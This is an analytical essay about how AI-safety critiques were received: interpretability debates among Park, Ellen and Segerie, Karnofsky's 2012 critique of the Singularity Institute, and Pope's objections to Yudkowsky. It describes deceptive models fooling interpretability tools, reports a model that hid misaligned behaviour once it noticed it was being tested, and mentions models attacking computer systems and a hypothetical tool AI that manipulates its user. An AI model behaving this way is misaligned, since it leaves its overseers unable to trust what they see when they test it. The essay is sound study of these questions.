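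Ellen then said that he would not respond to another counterexample, because in dozens of conversations people had jumped from one to the next and almost never looked at the argument itself. His frustration is understandable, but counterexamples can test a claim that something is impossible in every case. He can fairly reject an example by saying how AGI differs from it, as he did here. If he refuses to consider examples, readers lose one of the few easy ways to check the argument. His reply to the cows is also hard to reconcile with Landry's estimate that the machinery would kill everyone within 500 years, because restraint that lasted for a few thousand years would refute that estimate.

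Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written on the long-term future of AI, had earlier made a more technical objection. He argued that self-copying space probes could keep their original instructions for an extremely long time, because digital systems can compare redundant copies and correct errors. If three copies of a file each have a one-in-a-million chance of an error at the same place between checks, a majority vote goes wrong about three times in a trillion. Biological evolution depends on copying errors, so machines that make almost no errors seem not to evolve in this way.

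Ellen and Landry replied that error correction protects the stored program but not its effects. They argued that a probe able to found a civilisation on another planet has to learn, and that what it learns will not match the original copy. Shulman agreed that error-correcting codes don't cover every change that comes from learning, but he thought that other mechanisms might keep such changes stable, and that an intact original program could go on evaluating them. The exchange narrowed the disagreement, since both sides accept that copying can be nearly perfect and now dispute whether an unchanging evaluator can recognise harmful changes in a system that has grown far more complex. Ellen applied much the same reasoning to interpretability, arguing that inspecting a model's internals cannot make AGI safe in the long run.

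### The model with Sandberg

An earlier commenter had asked Ellen for a short, fully specified argument, ideally in formal terms and based on a simple example. Ellen said these demands conflicted, because a simple model would leave things out and a complete one would be so long and unfamiliar that readers would give up. The commenter later withdrew the request as not very sensible, but still thought a partial toy model would help a lot.

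Sandberg agreed to help build a model, which Ellen calls the hashiness model after the hash functions cryptographers use to scramble data. Changing one letter of the input to a good hash function gives a completely different output, and there is no shortcut for predicting the result. The model covers all the sequences of outputs that self-maintaining machinery could produce, some of which would eventually make the world unlivable for humans. It is meant to determine how thoroughly the lethal sequences mix with the safe ones, and whether a control system simpler than the world could tell them apart.

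If lethal and safe outputs are thoroughly mixed, control fails. If one output in a million is lethal and the control system cannot tell which, the chance of surviving a million outputs is about 37 per cent, and the chance of surviving ten million is about 1 in 22,000. But if the lethal outputs are bunched together in recognisable regions, a fairly crude controller can avoid those regions without predicting every output in detail. Ordinary engineering relies on this kind of regularity. For example, a slightly thicker beam makes a slightly stronger bridge.

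The model would therefore turn the weakest step of Landry's argument into a specific question about how hash-like the effects of such machinery on human survival are. The autumn sceptic read the research proposal and did not expect the paper to be crankery. The sceptic thought the result would probably be something like Rice's theorem, correct but only slightly relevant to AI because its premises would be too strong. Ellen responded that the model would use conservative assumptions about the degree of mixing.

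Sandberg and two mathematicians were still working on the project when Ellen described it in the later dispute over the camp's funding. Ellen told Habryka it would be interesting to see his response once a core part of the argument was in mathematics that people in Habryka's circle could follow.

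## Three critiques of interpretability research

At the end of 2022, Ellen also used Landry's argument to criticise interpretability research. Two other writers criticised the same research at about that time or within the following year, and all three doubted that it would make advanced AI safe. A post by one of the other two writers drew 92 comments. A reader commented on Ellen's post to apologise for not having time to finish it.

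Mechanistic interpretability means working out what a neural network computes by examining its internal parts. Nobody writes the rules that a large language model follows. Training adjusts billions or trillions of numbers until the model predicts text well, so its developers don't know why it works. But researchers can record what every artificial neuron does while the model answers a question, switch parts off, and see what changes. This is how they found induction heads, for example, which are parts of the model that look back for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever followed it.

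Many neurons are harder to interpret because they seem to respond to several unrelated things. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a simplified example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", while 1 and 3 together mean "chair". A hundred neurons form 4,950 pairs, so a network could hold far more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers call this superposition, and they call each combination a feature. If they could find the features involved in lying, they might catch a model that was deceiving its makers.

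### Park and the missing shortcut

Peter S. Park, who came from the biological and social sciences, published *The limited upside of interpretability* in 2022. The paper is under 3,000 words long and rests on one idea, computational irreducibility. A system is computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its state after a million steps is to run all million. The Earth's orbit doesn't have this property, since astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without working through every day in between. Park took the idea from a group of ecologists who think many ecosystems are irreducible, which would explain why nobody predicts very well what an invasive species will do.

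Park thought that a very large neural network acting in the world would plausibly be irreducible too. If so, the quickest way to find out what it will do in a given setting is to run it there, and studying its circuits would not help much. He cited as a warning the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate a brain from the neurons up, which hundreds of neuroscientists boycotted as premature. He feared that Anthropic would waste its money in the same way. He preferred simple plans, such as limiting what an AI system can do, that rely on coarse models, much as physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules.

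The best reply came from a commenter who agreed that nobody will predict an AGI's behaviour in detail without running it. He wrote that interpretability researchers mostly want answers to a few coarse questions, such as whether the system is trying to kill everyone, and that those answers might be easy to extract even if the full behaviour is not. He called this picture unrealistically optimistic and claimed only that Park's argument did not rule it out.

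A small example shows why he was right about the logic. Suppose a rule squares an even number, adds 2, divides by a fixed even number a hundred digits long, and keeps the remainder, and we apply it a million times, each time to the previous result. In general nobody knows a quicker way to find the last number than to compute all the earlier ones. But anyone who reads the rule can see that the answer will be even. A computation can be irreducible in its details and still have a particular property that is easy to know with certainty, much as Rice's theorem is compatible with proofs about particular programs.

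The example doesn't show that we can read "intends to deceive us" off a trillion parameters as easily as we can read evenness off a one-line rule. The commenter granted that the difficulty of understanding brains was some evidence that we can't. He also pointed out that researchers, unlike neuroscientists, can read any part of a network with almost no effort, watch it throughout training, and build simpler networks to practise on. Park had considered these advantages and expected them to speed up progress only moderately.

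They also disagreed about the alternative. Park wanted to make experiments on dangerous systems safer, as high-security laboratories do for virology. The commenter asked how an experiment could reveal a deceptive model without giving it a real chance to betray anyone. The experimenters would have to fool the model into thinking it had one, and he expected that to be hard. Neither man persuaded the other, but each could say what the other believed and which part of it he rejected. That is more engagement than most outside critics get.

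### Ellen's message log

A friend pointed Ellen to Park's post at the end of a long exchange of messages about interpretability. Ellen pasted his side of the exchange into the post's comments, then published an edited version as a post of his own, *Why mechanistic interpretability does not and cannot contribute to long-term AGI safety*. It has nearly twenty headings. An early section covers a side issue, why Yudkowsky does not campaign to prevent AGI altogether, and the last few contain remarks and an email from an unnamed "polymath researcher", who is probably Landry.

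Ellen argued mainly that safety depends on how a system's changing internals interact with the world around it, so inspecting the internals alone cannot settle whether the system is safe. He added a numbered list of technical limits. He also wrote at the top of the post that he had left out his reasons for thinking every possible kind of inspection would fail. Those reasons were substrate-needs convergence, Landry's claim that self-maintaining machinery would slowly make the Earth lethal to people. A careful reader could therefore finish the post without seeing the argument meant to justify "cannot".

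One commenter did work through the list, and objected that it proved far too much. Every computer program with inputs and outputs affects the world through its surroundings, and at least six of Ellen's numbered arguments applied to any such program. People understand some programs well enough to be useful, so those arguments could not show that nobody could usefully understand a neural network. Another commenter compared Ellen to someone who dismisses antibiotics because many infections aren't bacterial, which would do little to persuade a person who thought bacterial infections were a major risk.

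These objections are stronger against the title than against what Ellen seems to have meant. He could grant that interpretability will catch some deception and still hold that this won't keep people alive for centuries. But then interpretability would contribute something, and he had said that it could not.

The commenter who had answered Park also replied to Ellen, beginning, "I'm afraid I won't have time to read this entire post." He said some of the arguments looked very similar to Park's and linked to his earlier response, which he thought more or less applied here too. He added that Ellen probably had further points that he was not addressing.

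This seems fair as triage. Ellen had posted the same material under Park's essay, so he had little reason to object to someone connecting the two. The commenter admitted how little he had read, and the answer he linked to had substance. Linking to it also took almost no time, while a point-by-point reply might have taken an evening.

It did miss something, though. Ellen replied that the commenter's examples, an AI that means to kill everyone and one that tries to scam people for money, were the most straightforward kinds of misalignment to detect. If people died from side effects that no part of the machinery intended, a perfect detector of bad intentions would find nothing. Park's essay does not contain this argument, so a reply to Park does not address it. As with the wide tyres, the listener mistook an unusual argument for a familiar one that it resembles.

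Reading to the end would not have helped much, because the post contained no argument for those side effects. Ellen could have stated the difference from Park in one sentence at the top. The commenter would then have known that his old answer did not cover it, though he might still not have read Landry.

### Segerie and the field's own list

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who works at the French AI safety centre CESIA and had taught interpretability to students, published *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* in August 2023. It takes about half an hour to read. Neel Nanda, one of the field's best-known researchers, had compiled a list of 20 ways interpretability might reduce the risks of AI, and Segerie answered them one by one. He thanked Nanda and thirteen other people for feedback and discussion.

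Segerie was most confident in his criticism of what Nanda calls enumerative safety, the hope of listing every feature in a model and checking each for danger. He argued that single features are neither safe nor dangerous. A feature that responds to pictures of guns could belong to a system that threatens people or to one that protects them. A model's awareness of its own situation is probably built from harmless pieces, such as the date and what its user needs, and removing these would make the model worse at its job. There would also be too much to check, since if any set of neurons might carry a meaning, a layer of only 300 neurons has about 10⁹⁰ sets. Researchers at Anthropic were trying to avoid that search with dictionary learning, a method for learning which combinations a network uses. Segerie knew of this work and doubted that it would answer his first objection.

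On deception, Segerie relied on a scale of eight levels of interpretability proposed by Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. Only the top two levels offered some way to deal with deceptive models, and Segerie thought the field had reached level two. He preferred to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, because he expected the first dangerous systems to need writing for any plan complicated enough to matter.

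He also thought the work might do harm, because understanding networks better helps people build stronger ones and because the research lets companies look careful. He thought it attracted too many beginners as well. At ARENA, a training programme for would-be safety researchers, 14 of the 16 final projects in June 2023 were on interpretability. Someone who had helped run the course replied that the projects were there to teach engineering, and that his own alternative to interpretability had been a career in finance, not another kind of safety work.

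Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's post received 96 points on the Alignment Forum, and LessWrong later included it among its best posts of 2023. Many of the 92 comments disagreed with it, including the highest-rated one, by Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI safety at DeepMind and OpenAI. Ngo wrote that nobody can list the benefits of a scientific breakthrough in advance, and asked readers to imagine Galileo having to justify astronomy by its practical uses. Segerie replied that this argument would defend any research. Ngo then gave a narrower test, which was to look for deep problems with striking phenomena and quick feedback from experiments. He thought interpretability met it.

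Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that had itself done interpretability work, took a view closer to Segerie's. He thought mechanistic interpretability would have to meet a very ambitious standard to be useful. Researchers would need to explain almost any randomly chosen part of a model so well that an AI rebuilt from such explanations would match one trained with 90 per cent of the original computing power. He estimated that the explanation of a trillion-parameter model would run to 200,000 pages or more. Researchers had so far fallen far short of this standard, even on parts they had picked for being easy.

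Segerie argued that interpretability could speed up dangerous AI, and that a model trained against an interpretability tool would learn to fool it. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that both objections apply to nearly any method of building aligned models, so it was unclear why Segerie singled out interpretability. This may be the main weakness of the critique. Segerie agreed that his concern was broader. He thought governance deserved more of the money and talent that went to alignment, and had chosen interpretability as a comparatively narrow target, partly to practice his writing. This emerged only through a long discussion, which few outside critics get.

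### What differed

The three critiques differ most obviously in vocabulary. Segerie used the field's own terms, for readers who already knew them. Park introduced one outside concept and spent several paragraphs explaining it. Ellen needed readers to adopt a whole way of thinking about machinery and environments, much of which was explained elsewhere.

The claims also differed in strength. Ellen argued that interpretability cannot contribute to safety, so a single way in which it could would refute him. Segerie's "almost every" is far easier to defend, because the claim in his title would still hold if he were wrong about two or three of Nanda's 20 items. Park claimed less than either, mainly that interpretability was unlikely to provide a reliable safety plan. But boldness alone did not put readers off. Segerie called enumerative safety "doomed from the start", and admitted in his opening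 lines that he had erred towards overly strong claims so that people would argue with him about precise points.

Segerie had more standing in the community than Park, and more goodwill than Ellen by the end of these disputes. But Park also thanked ten people for comments on a draft, including Gwern, a writer well known on LessWrong, so insider endorsement cannot be the whole explanation. It may matter more whether a critic seems to know the field. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a later defence of the research, recommends Segerie's post as well argued and says other material with similar claims seems "low context".

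Segerie's use of Nanda's list probably helped in a more practical way. Each objection addressed a benefit that somebody had proposed. Park's commenter had similarly suggested that Park apply his argument to specific examples of how people wanted to use interpretability. Segerie's sections were also mostly independent, so a reader who got lost in one could go on to the next. At the top, he directed anyone with very little time to the two-minute part he was surest of.

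Ellen also commented under Segerie's post, which allows a closer comparison. He compared attempts to build a safely aligned AGI with medieval attempts to build perpetual motion machines, and linked to Park's post and his own. Ngo appears to have replied that such confident pessimism was "wildly miscalibrated" and that the disagreement was so large that it was probably not worth discussing much further. In the same thread, Ngo argued with Segerie for several rounds. The venue was the same this time and Ellen's comment was short, so neither obscurity nor length explains the difference very well. It might be explained by the size of Ellen's claim, his reputation, or a judgement that he was simply wrong.

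Comparing the three posts does not show which of these causes mattered. Segerie had the advantage on every count, Ellen had it on none, and Park was somewhere between, so any one of the differences could have produced the result. Segerie's arguments may also have been better. His timing was good too, because by the summer of 2023 many newcomers were deciding whether to go into interpretability and had a practical reason to read him. One later reader opened the post to see whether it would talk him out of such work. It mostly didn't, but he still thought everyone considering the field should have to read it. Measuring the effect of vocabulary or reputation would require publishing several versions of the same argument to comparable readers.

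### Where the question stands

Segerie later said that some of his claims had turned out wrong and that he had grown more hopeful about the research, mainly because of sparse autoencoders, the networks researchers train to do dictionary learning. Nanda, meanwhile, was growing less hopeful.

In 2025 Nanda argued that interpretability was unlikely to give highly reliable protection against deceptive AI, though he had once believed it would. The usual argument for interpretability is that a clever deceptive AI can say whatever its makers want to hear but would struggle to fake its thoughts. Nanda replied that people who make this argument hold behavioural tests to a very high standard but forget to apply that standard to interpretability, whose tools make errors that researchers do not know how to remove. More generally, he doubted that anyone could be very confident about a complex property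 of a complex system across unpredictable situations. He was unsure how far this would hold if future AI systems took over the research.

That general doubt sounds much like Park's, but many people would reach the same conclusion after years of work with unreliable tools, and there is no evidence that Nanda got it from Park. Nanda commented on Segerie's draft in 2023, which proves only that he knew the objections.

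Nanda's practical conclusion also differed from Park's. He wanted to keep interpretability as one imperfect check among several. Suppose that reading a model's outputs misses 10 per cent of deceptions and an interpretability tool misses half. If the two fail independently, together they miss only 5 per cent. If the tool misses every deception that reading the outputs misses, it adds nothing. In either case, the combined detection rate is well below the 99.9 per cent that Nanda suggested as a rough standard of high reliability.

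At the end of that year, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. Their reasons were mostly empirical. Sparse autoencoders left errors that showed no sign of going away, and simpler methods often did as well or better on practical tasks. They wrote that they had learned little in their first six months of work on sparse autoencoders because they had judged them by technical scores rather than by whether they were useful. This supports Segerie's complaint that the field did not know what it was aiming for. The team credited people in academia and the safety community with helping them reach these conclusions, but this doesn't show that any of the three posts changed their minds.

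One of their examples counts against Segerie's view that almost anything people did with interpretability could be done better without it. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero because the model had become good at noticing that it was being tested. Researchers found the internal direction associated with that suspicion and subtracted it, and misaligned behaviour reappeared in about 8 per cent of cases. The behavioural tests had failed for much the reason that Park's commenter gave in 2022, and a crude intervention on the internals, which required very little understanding of how the model worked, partly repaired them.

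Researchers are still pursuing the larger ambition. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire reported that roughly 90 per cent of the neuron responses he had sampled in one large language model had a single main function, which suggests that much of the apparent jumble had ordinary causes. *I Can See Everything* collects reactions to the work, which ranged from calling interpretability all but solved to calling the work fine. If Cammarata is right, the pessimists of 2022 and 2023 overestimated how hard networks are to read, but Segerie's point that harmless parts can add up to a dangerous whole would still need an answer.

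On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved from trying to understand networks completely towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that a complete account had proved difficult, as the critics expected. But he also said that safety work now needed interpretability more. Investigators wanted to know what Anthropic's models had been "thinking" when they attacked real computer systems. Newer models could also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so the chain of thought, which Segerie had hoped to rely on, was becoming less dependable. The team had turned to methods that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic was already running monitors based on these methods, though Lindsey did not consider them reliable enough to be the main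 line of defence.

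## Holden Karnofsky's 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute

Unlike Segerie, Holden Karnofsky did not work in the field he criticised. He was co-executive director of GiveWell, which studies charities and recommends a few of them to donors. In 2012 he wrote a long critique of the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit where Yudkowsky worked and one of the first organisations to study alignment. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. Its staff answered him at length and admitted that some of his harshest criticisms were true.

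Karnofsky had known about the institute's ideas since 2007. When GiveWell (2010) announced on its blog that he would attend the institute's annual conference, he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed at them. But he did not think the institute was a good choice for donors. Karnofsky (2011) interviewed its staff, who then corrected his notes. A few months later, he and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute, edited a transcript of a call in which they had argued about AI (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, joined the call and reviewed a draft of the critique.

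### Three objections

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) first restated the institute's position in his own words. As he described it, the institute thought someone might build an AGI within 20 to 100 years. The AGI would try to maximise a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score, and nobody would be able to stop it. It would therefore wipe people out unless its makers had chosen the function with great care. The institute called an AI with a safe utility function "Friendly" and wanted to work out how to build one.

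Karnofsky's first objection was that an AI designed to be Friendly would be extremely dangerous even if its makers did everything the institute recommended. He put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent even with a formal argument for the AI's Friendliness that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked. Cryptographers often prove that a scheme is secure and later find a mistake in the proof or in their definition of security, despite decades of practice. Karnofsky thought complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct the errors. He admitted he had no tight argument for this.

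The second objection became the best known. Google Maps scores many routes and shows the best one to a driver, who is free to ignore it. Karnofsky called software of this kind a tool. An agent would calculate the best route in the same way and then drive there. If programmers can write the calculation as a separate step, they can have the program display the result instead of acting on it. A tool would have no goal that it could serve by tricking its user, so Karnofsky thought people could use a very capable one fairly safely, and even ask it how to build a Friendly agent.

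Karnofsky complained that the institute had assumed an AGI would be an agent. Its supporters often referred him to a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro on what is now called instrumental convergence. But Omohundro had defined AI as a system that has goals and acts on them, which was the point in dispute.

The tool argument has an obvious weakness, because anyone who can build an AI without the last step, acting on its conclusions, can also add that step. Karnofsky had heard the objection that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone so reckless would not stop to apply a theory of Friendliness either, so the remedy was security measures against such people.

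His third objection was that the institute's scenario required too many things to happen in a particular way. It seemed to need a sudden jump from specialised programs to AGI. If ordinary AI tools improved steadily instead, they would change the world and give people much better ways to study AGI, which would make earlier theories useless. He thought it more than 90 per cent likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would not matter. If his two estimates are independent, the chance that a theory of Friendliness would be both relevant and successful is less than 1 per cent.

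Some supporters had told Karnofsky that even a tiny chance was worth paying for, since the survival of humanity was at stake. He rejected this reasoning and pointed out that Yudkowsky did too.

Karnofsky also doubted the organisation itself. It had few impressive endorsements or achievements, yet its supporters seemed to think they were unusually rational. He suspected that this belief led them to blame other people's irrationality when an argument failed, instead of improving the argument. In 2009 someone had stolen $118,803 from the institute, 22 per cent of its budget that year. He concluded that withholding donations would probably do more for the institute's mission than giving.

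### What the institute conceded

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, had read a draft, and Karnofsky printed his response at the top of the post. Muehlhauser generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or incorrect but not clearly answered in the institute's writing.

In the comments, Muehlhauser listed changes since September 2011, including a donor database, a strategic plan and several people to watch the bank accounts. Yudkowsky added that these changes required more money than the institute had had in earlier years. Muehlhauser disagreed, writing that many of them had cost little, that the advice was in *Nonprofits for Dummies*, and that the problem had been "a gap in general rationality". He also wrote that as an intern in 2011 he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate. This was unusually frank for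 a director commenting on a post that advised people not to donate. However, the reforms began eight months before the post, so the critique did not cause them.

Yudkowsky replied to the tool argument in June. He accepted that a tool might be the best design, but not that it would be simple or that the institute had been negligent for not discussing it. He argued that Google Maps does not check every route, and a program solving harder problems could not check every plan, so the program's advice would depend on how it searched. Users might also be unable to judge the advice. For example, a chess computer's full explanation for a pawn move is a tree of billions of possible positions.

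The designers could require explanations that people understand, but then the program would have to predict how each explanation would affect its user. In an example Yudkowsky adapted from a LessWrong reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program replies that the patient is certain to die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction correct.

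Yudkowsky also noted that well-known thinkers about AI, including Marvin Minsky and Isaac Asimov, had not seen tool AI as the obvious solution. This is a fair but partial defence against a charge of negligence, because Karnofsky had already noted that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, seemed to have something similar in mind in a comment on one of Yudkowsky's own essays.

In the comments that followed, Karnofsky said that programmers regularly give people an understandable view of software whose calculations nobody could follow, as Google Maps does. Yudkowsky replied with the example of the program that won Netflix's competition to predict film ratings. It combined 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be much harder to find out why it made a given prediction. Karnofsky suspected that its engineers had good ways of finding out. Neither persuaded the other, but they had narrowed part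 of their disagreement to a question that someone could investigate.

In July, Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012) covered the remaining points. He agreed that the institute's arguments were often vague and that Friendly AI was very hard to build, and he suggested more reasons it might be impossible. But he argued that the first objection mattered only if there was a safer alternative, so it depended on the second. He added that even if six teams carefully built tools, a seventh could build an agent. He also denied that the institute's case required a sudden jump to AGI, and said the institute wanted specialists who could judge which research would still be useful as circumstances changed.

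Karnofsky replied that there might be safer approaches that nobody had thought of yet. He accepted that some of his criticisms were weaker if the institute's mission was to reduce AI risk by any suitable means, but said that such a broad mission required stronger evidence of the institute's ability. Both sides agreed that some of their remaining disagreement came from deeper differences over how to weigh small chances of enormous benefits.

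### Why it got answers

Money is the obvious explanation for the institute's response to Karnofsky. GiveWell's followers had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate the institute, and Karnofsky said that if he changed his mind he would probably try to raise funds for it. A small charity has good reason to answer someone who might do that, whatever the quality of his argument. Ellen had nothing comparable to offer the people he asked to read Landry.

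Money doesn't explain the content of the replies so well. In the comments under *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, a commenter, apparently Muehlhauser, worried that a charity might lose donations by explaining itself in detail, because every extra statement gives supporters something else to disagree with. If raising money had been the institute's only aim, a short and gracious reply would have been safer. Readers with no budget to protect also took the critique seriously. One called it "excellent" and reposted part of it in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique* so that the length of the full critique would not bury the discussion.

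Karnofsky had also given the institute good reason to reply. He warned that he could not read every comment, but promised to consider up to 50,000 words endorsed by its director or board. Weak material would lower his opinion of the institute, which gave its staff a reason to choose their best arguments. At 250 words a minute, 50,000 words is 3 hours and 20 minutes of reading. The institute used 13,940 words, which would take less than an hour. He also said other evidence might change his mind, such as clear public statements from two prominent supporters, Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, that they agreed with the institute's arguments.

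His preparation also mattered, because it made him hard to mistake for a beginner who had never heard the standard reply. He had read most of Yudkowsky's Sequences, a series of essays totaling more than a million words, or about 67 hours of reading. He knew the usual answers to the tool idea from his conversations with supporters, and he responded to three of them in advance. He also wrote plainly and used a familiar example. One reader commenting on Muehlhauser's reply compared Karnofsky's post to an intriguing short story and the reply to a dry paper.

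Finally, Karnofsky criticised one organisation, whose director could respond on its behalf, while Landry's argument applies to everyone who might build AGI, so nobody in particular has to respond.

Karnofsky had all of these factors in his favor at once, so any guess at each one's share would be falsely precise. His influence over donors probably made some reply very likely. It is less likely to explain why replies engaged with his argument, for which his reading and conversations seem to matter more. An unknown critic who matched him in everything except influence over donors might write an equally good critique that nobody felt obliged to read.

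### How he changed his mind

The authorised replies did not persuade Karnofsky, but the conversations continued. Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records one of them. Three months later, Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014) recorded another, about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Although they had been debating in public for almost two years, Muehlhauser asked Karnofsky for his views near the start because "last time I guessed, I was apparently wrong".

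On 6 September 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had changed his mind about the risks of advanced AI. By then he worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that had grown out of GiveWell and was funding work on those risks. He explained his reasons more fully in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*.

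The most important reason concerned the silence of experts. Karnofsky had believed that any subject so important would have experts, and that if they ignored the institute, they probably had a strong refutation they had not bothered to publish. His best guess was that the refutation involved the difference between tools and agents.

In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on machine learning. He gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the institute's concerns, or afraid of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing them. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky thought its message was very similar to the institute's, though clearer and more careful, and he expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it received a lot of praise, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher,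 agreed that there was a problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing. He saw no AI researcher make the tool argument he had made, although a later survey did find a cluster of experts who regard AI as a controllable tool. Reports from a conference in early 2015 convinced him that there was no hidden refutation.

Karnofsky mistakenly treated experts' silence as a judgment on the institute's arguments. Suppose experts stay silent nine times in ten, whether they have a good refutation or have never thought about the question. Their silence then gives no information about whether a refutation exists. He had not expected that so many experts had never thought about the question.

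Technical developments also weakened Karnofsky's tool argument. As he learned more about deep learning and about reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, it seemed to him that an agent might be easier to build than a tool, and that people might be unable to see how either reached its conclusions. He still thought tools had some potential. Gwern later argued, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that agents would outcompete tools because they are more useful and better at learning. Chatbots that mostly answered questions supported Karnofsky's view for a few years, until companies began turning the same models into agents.

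His other reasons were that MIRI had become better organised and that he had come to respect the thinking of some people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Shulman, who had argued with Landry and Ellen about space probes, particularly impressed him.

Karnofsky says he understood the basic logic of the case for AI risk before he accepted it, so missing steps cannot be the main reason he took so long. He had talked to the institute's supporters for years without agreeing with them. His disagreement depended on what machine-learning researchers knew, which the institute could not settle by explaining its own views more clearly. He learned it by meeting people close to those researchers and watching how the field reacted to a book. Ellen advises people to spend months with Landry's argument, but Karnofsky's experience suggests that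 some of that time would be better spent finding out why other experts are not persuaded.

### Persuasion or conformity

Long contact can also change people's minds by making disagreement uncomfortable. Karnofsky raised this possibility himself. In 2016 he shared a house with Nick Beckstead, a colleague with strong ties to effective altruism, and worked with many others in the movement. He thought his changing social circle had played a relatively minor part, and added that his other housemates were less involved. But people who adopt their friends' opinions usually feel that the reasons persuaded them, so his own estimate isn't conclusive.

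Some of Karnofsky's evidence also came through friends. Around 2011, friends in technical fields often found the tool idea intuitive, which made him more confident in it. After he moved, different friends told him about colleagues who had no good answer to the institute, and he grew less confident. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2015 conference, was worried about AI, so the researchers who attended were probably more sympathetic to its concerns than their colleagues were.

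Anyone could check how AI researchers had responded to *Superintelligence*, and the response was the opposite of what Karnofsky had predicted. He still thought that many members of the movement, including those he most admired, put too little weight on learning from practical results. He added that people who held his old views were not necessarily unreasonable.

The order of events makes the two explanations harder to separate. In June 2014, shortly before Bostrom's book came out, Karnofsky was already guessing that researchers' inaction did not come from justified confidence. Private conversations had started to change his mind before the public evidence appeared.

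## Quintin Pope's objections to Eliezer Yudkowsky, and a book written to close the gap

Karnofsky had talked to the Singularity Institute's staff and supporters for years before he published. Quintin Pope, the alignment researcher who had also argued with Ellen, knew Yudkowsky's work at least as well, but he chose to answer an interview. In early 2023 Yudkowsky told the hosts of Bankless, a podcast mainly about cryptocurrency, that AI was almost certain to end humanity. *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) answers him claim by claim, in more than 9,000 words.

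Pope called himself an "alignment insider" and put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 5 per cent. He had noticed that optimists rarely engaged with the pessimists' arguments. He cited the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks small groups with odd beliefs develop a private language that sceptics don't bother to learn, so the sceptics attack the conclusion as implausible and ignore the reasoning. Pope wanted to respond to the reasoning itself. He had first tried to answer every argument for doom he had ever heard, but kept getting discouraged because there were so many. The interview gave him a list of manageable length, as Nanda's 20 items did for Segerie.

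### Ice cream

Yudkowsky often argues from evolution. Natural selection optimised our ancestors for one thing, inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of their genes they left in later generations. Yet people don't want that. They use contraception, and they eat ice cream, which satisfies their inherited tastes better than any food that existed when those tastes evolved. Yudkowsky infers that training an AI on one objective may likewise produce one with different goals. Developers train AIs by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's numbers step by step to improve its score, and he doubts that this method can give an AI whatever goal they choose.

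Pope thinks the comparison matches up the wrong things. He divides every learner, human or artificial, into three levels.

| What the level does | In a person | In an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what the learner has learned | Connections between brain cells | Weights, the network's adjustable numbers |
| Applies it to the present situation | Brain activity | Activations |

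Evolution acts on the genome, so each generation has to learn its skills and values afresh. Gradient descent acts directly on the weights, which hold an AI's knowledge and habits. Evolution's real counterpart would therefore be someone who edits the training code between runs and never touches the weights. Pope compares this to trying to land a plane at a particular airport by choosing the shape of its fuselage before takeoff, without knowing where the airport is. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution had no way to favour brains that valued it. An AI, however, will presumably have a concept of human values while developers are still training it.

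This changes the ice cream example. In Yudkowsky's version, evolution trained humans on gazelle meat, and their behaviour went wrong when ice cream became available. In Pope's version, evolution built a brain that rewards sugar, fat and salt. A child today eats ice cream, gets the reward and learns to want more. The prehistoric human and the modern one are two learners who grew up on different diets, and each came to like what their brain rewarded. This differs from the case alignment researchers fear, in which a single system behaves well in training and badly afterwards. Pope's lesson from the example was "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". He admitted that this was not easy, partly because developers often train the reward function too and don't know exactly what it rewards.

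A reader asked whether this amounted to telling developers to use the true reward function. This is a reasonable challenge, because nobody can write down a reward function that captures everything people care about. Pope replied that he was only denying that ice cream illustrated the failure Yudkowsky had in mind, not proposing a method.

A different reply seems more damaging. Developers choose the rewards only while they control the training. If an AI keeps learning after release, it will have experiences that nobody selected. Like evolution, its developers will have fixed the reward mechanism without controlling what triggers it. Someone else answered that developers could avoid this by logging the events that surprised the AI and retraining it in batches. How well the analogy holds therefore depends partly on how people build the system. A commenter under *Natural selection vs gradient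 descent* made a similar point, that if future systems do a lot of learning how to learn, evolution may be a better analogy for them than human childhood.

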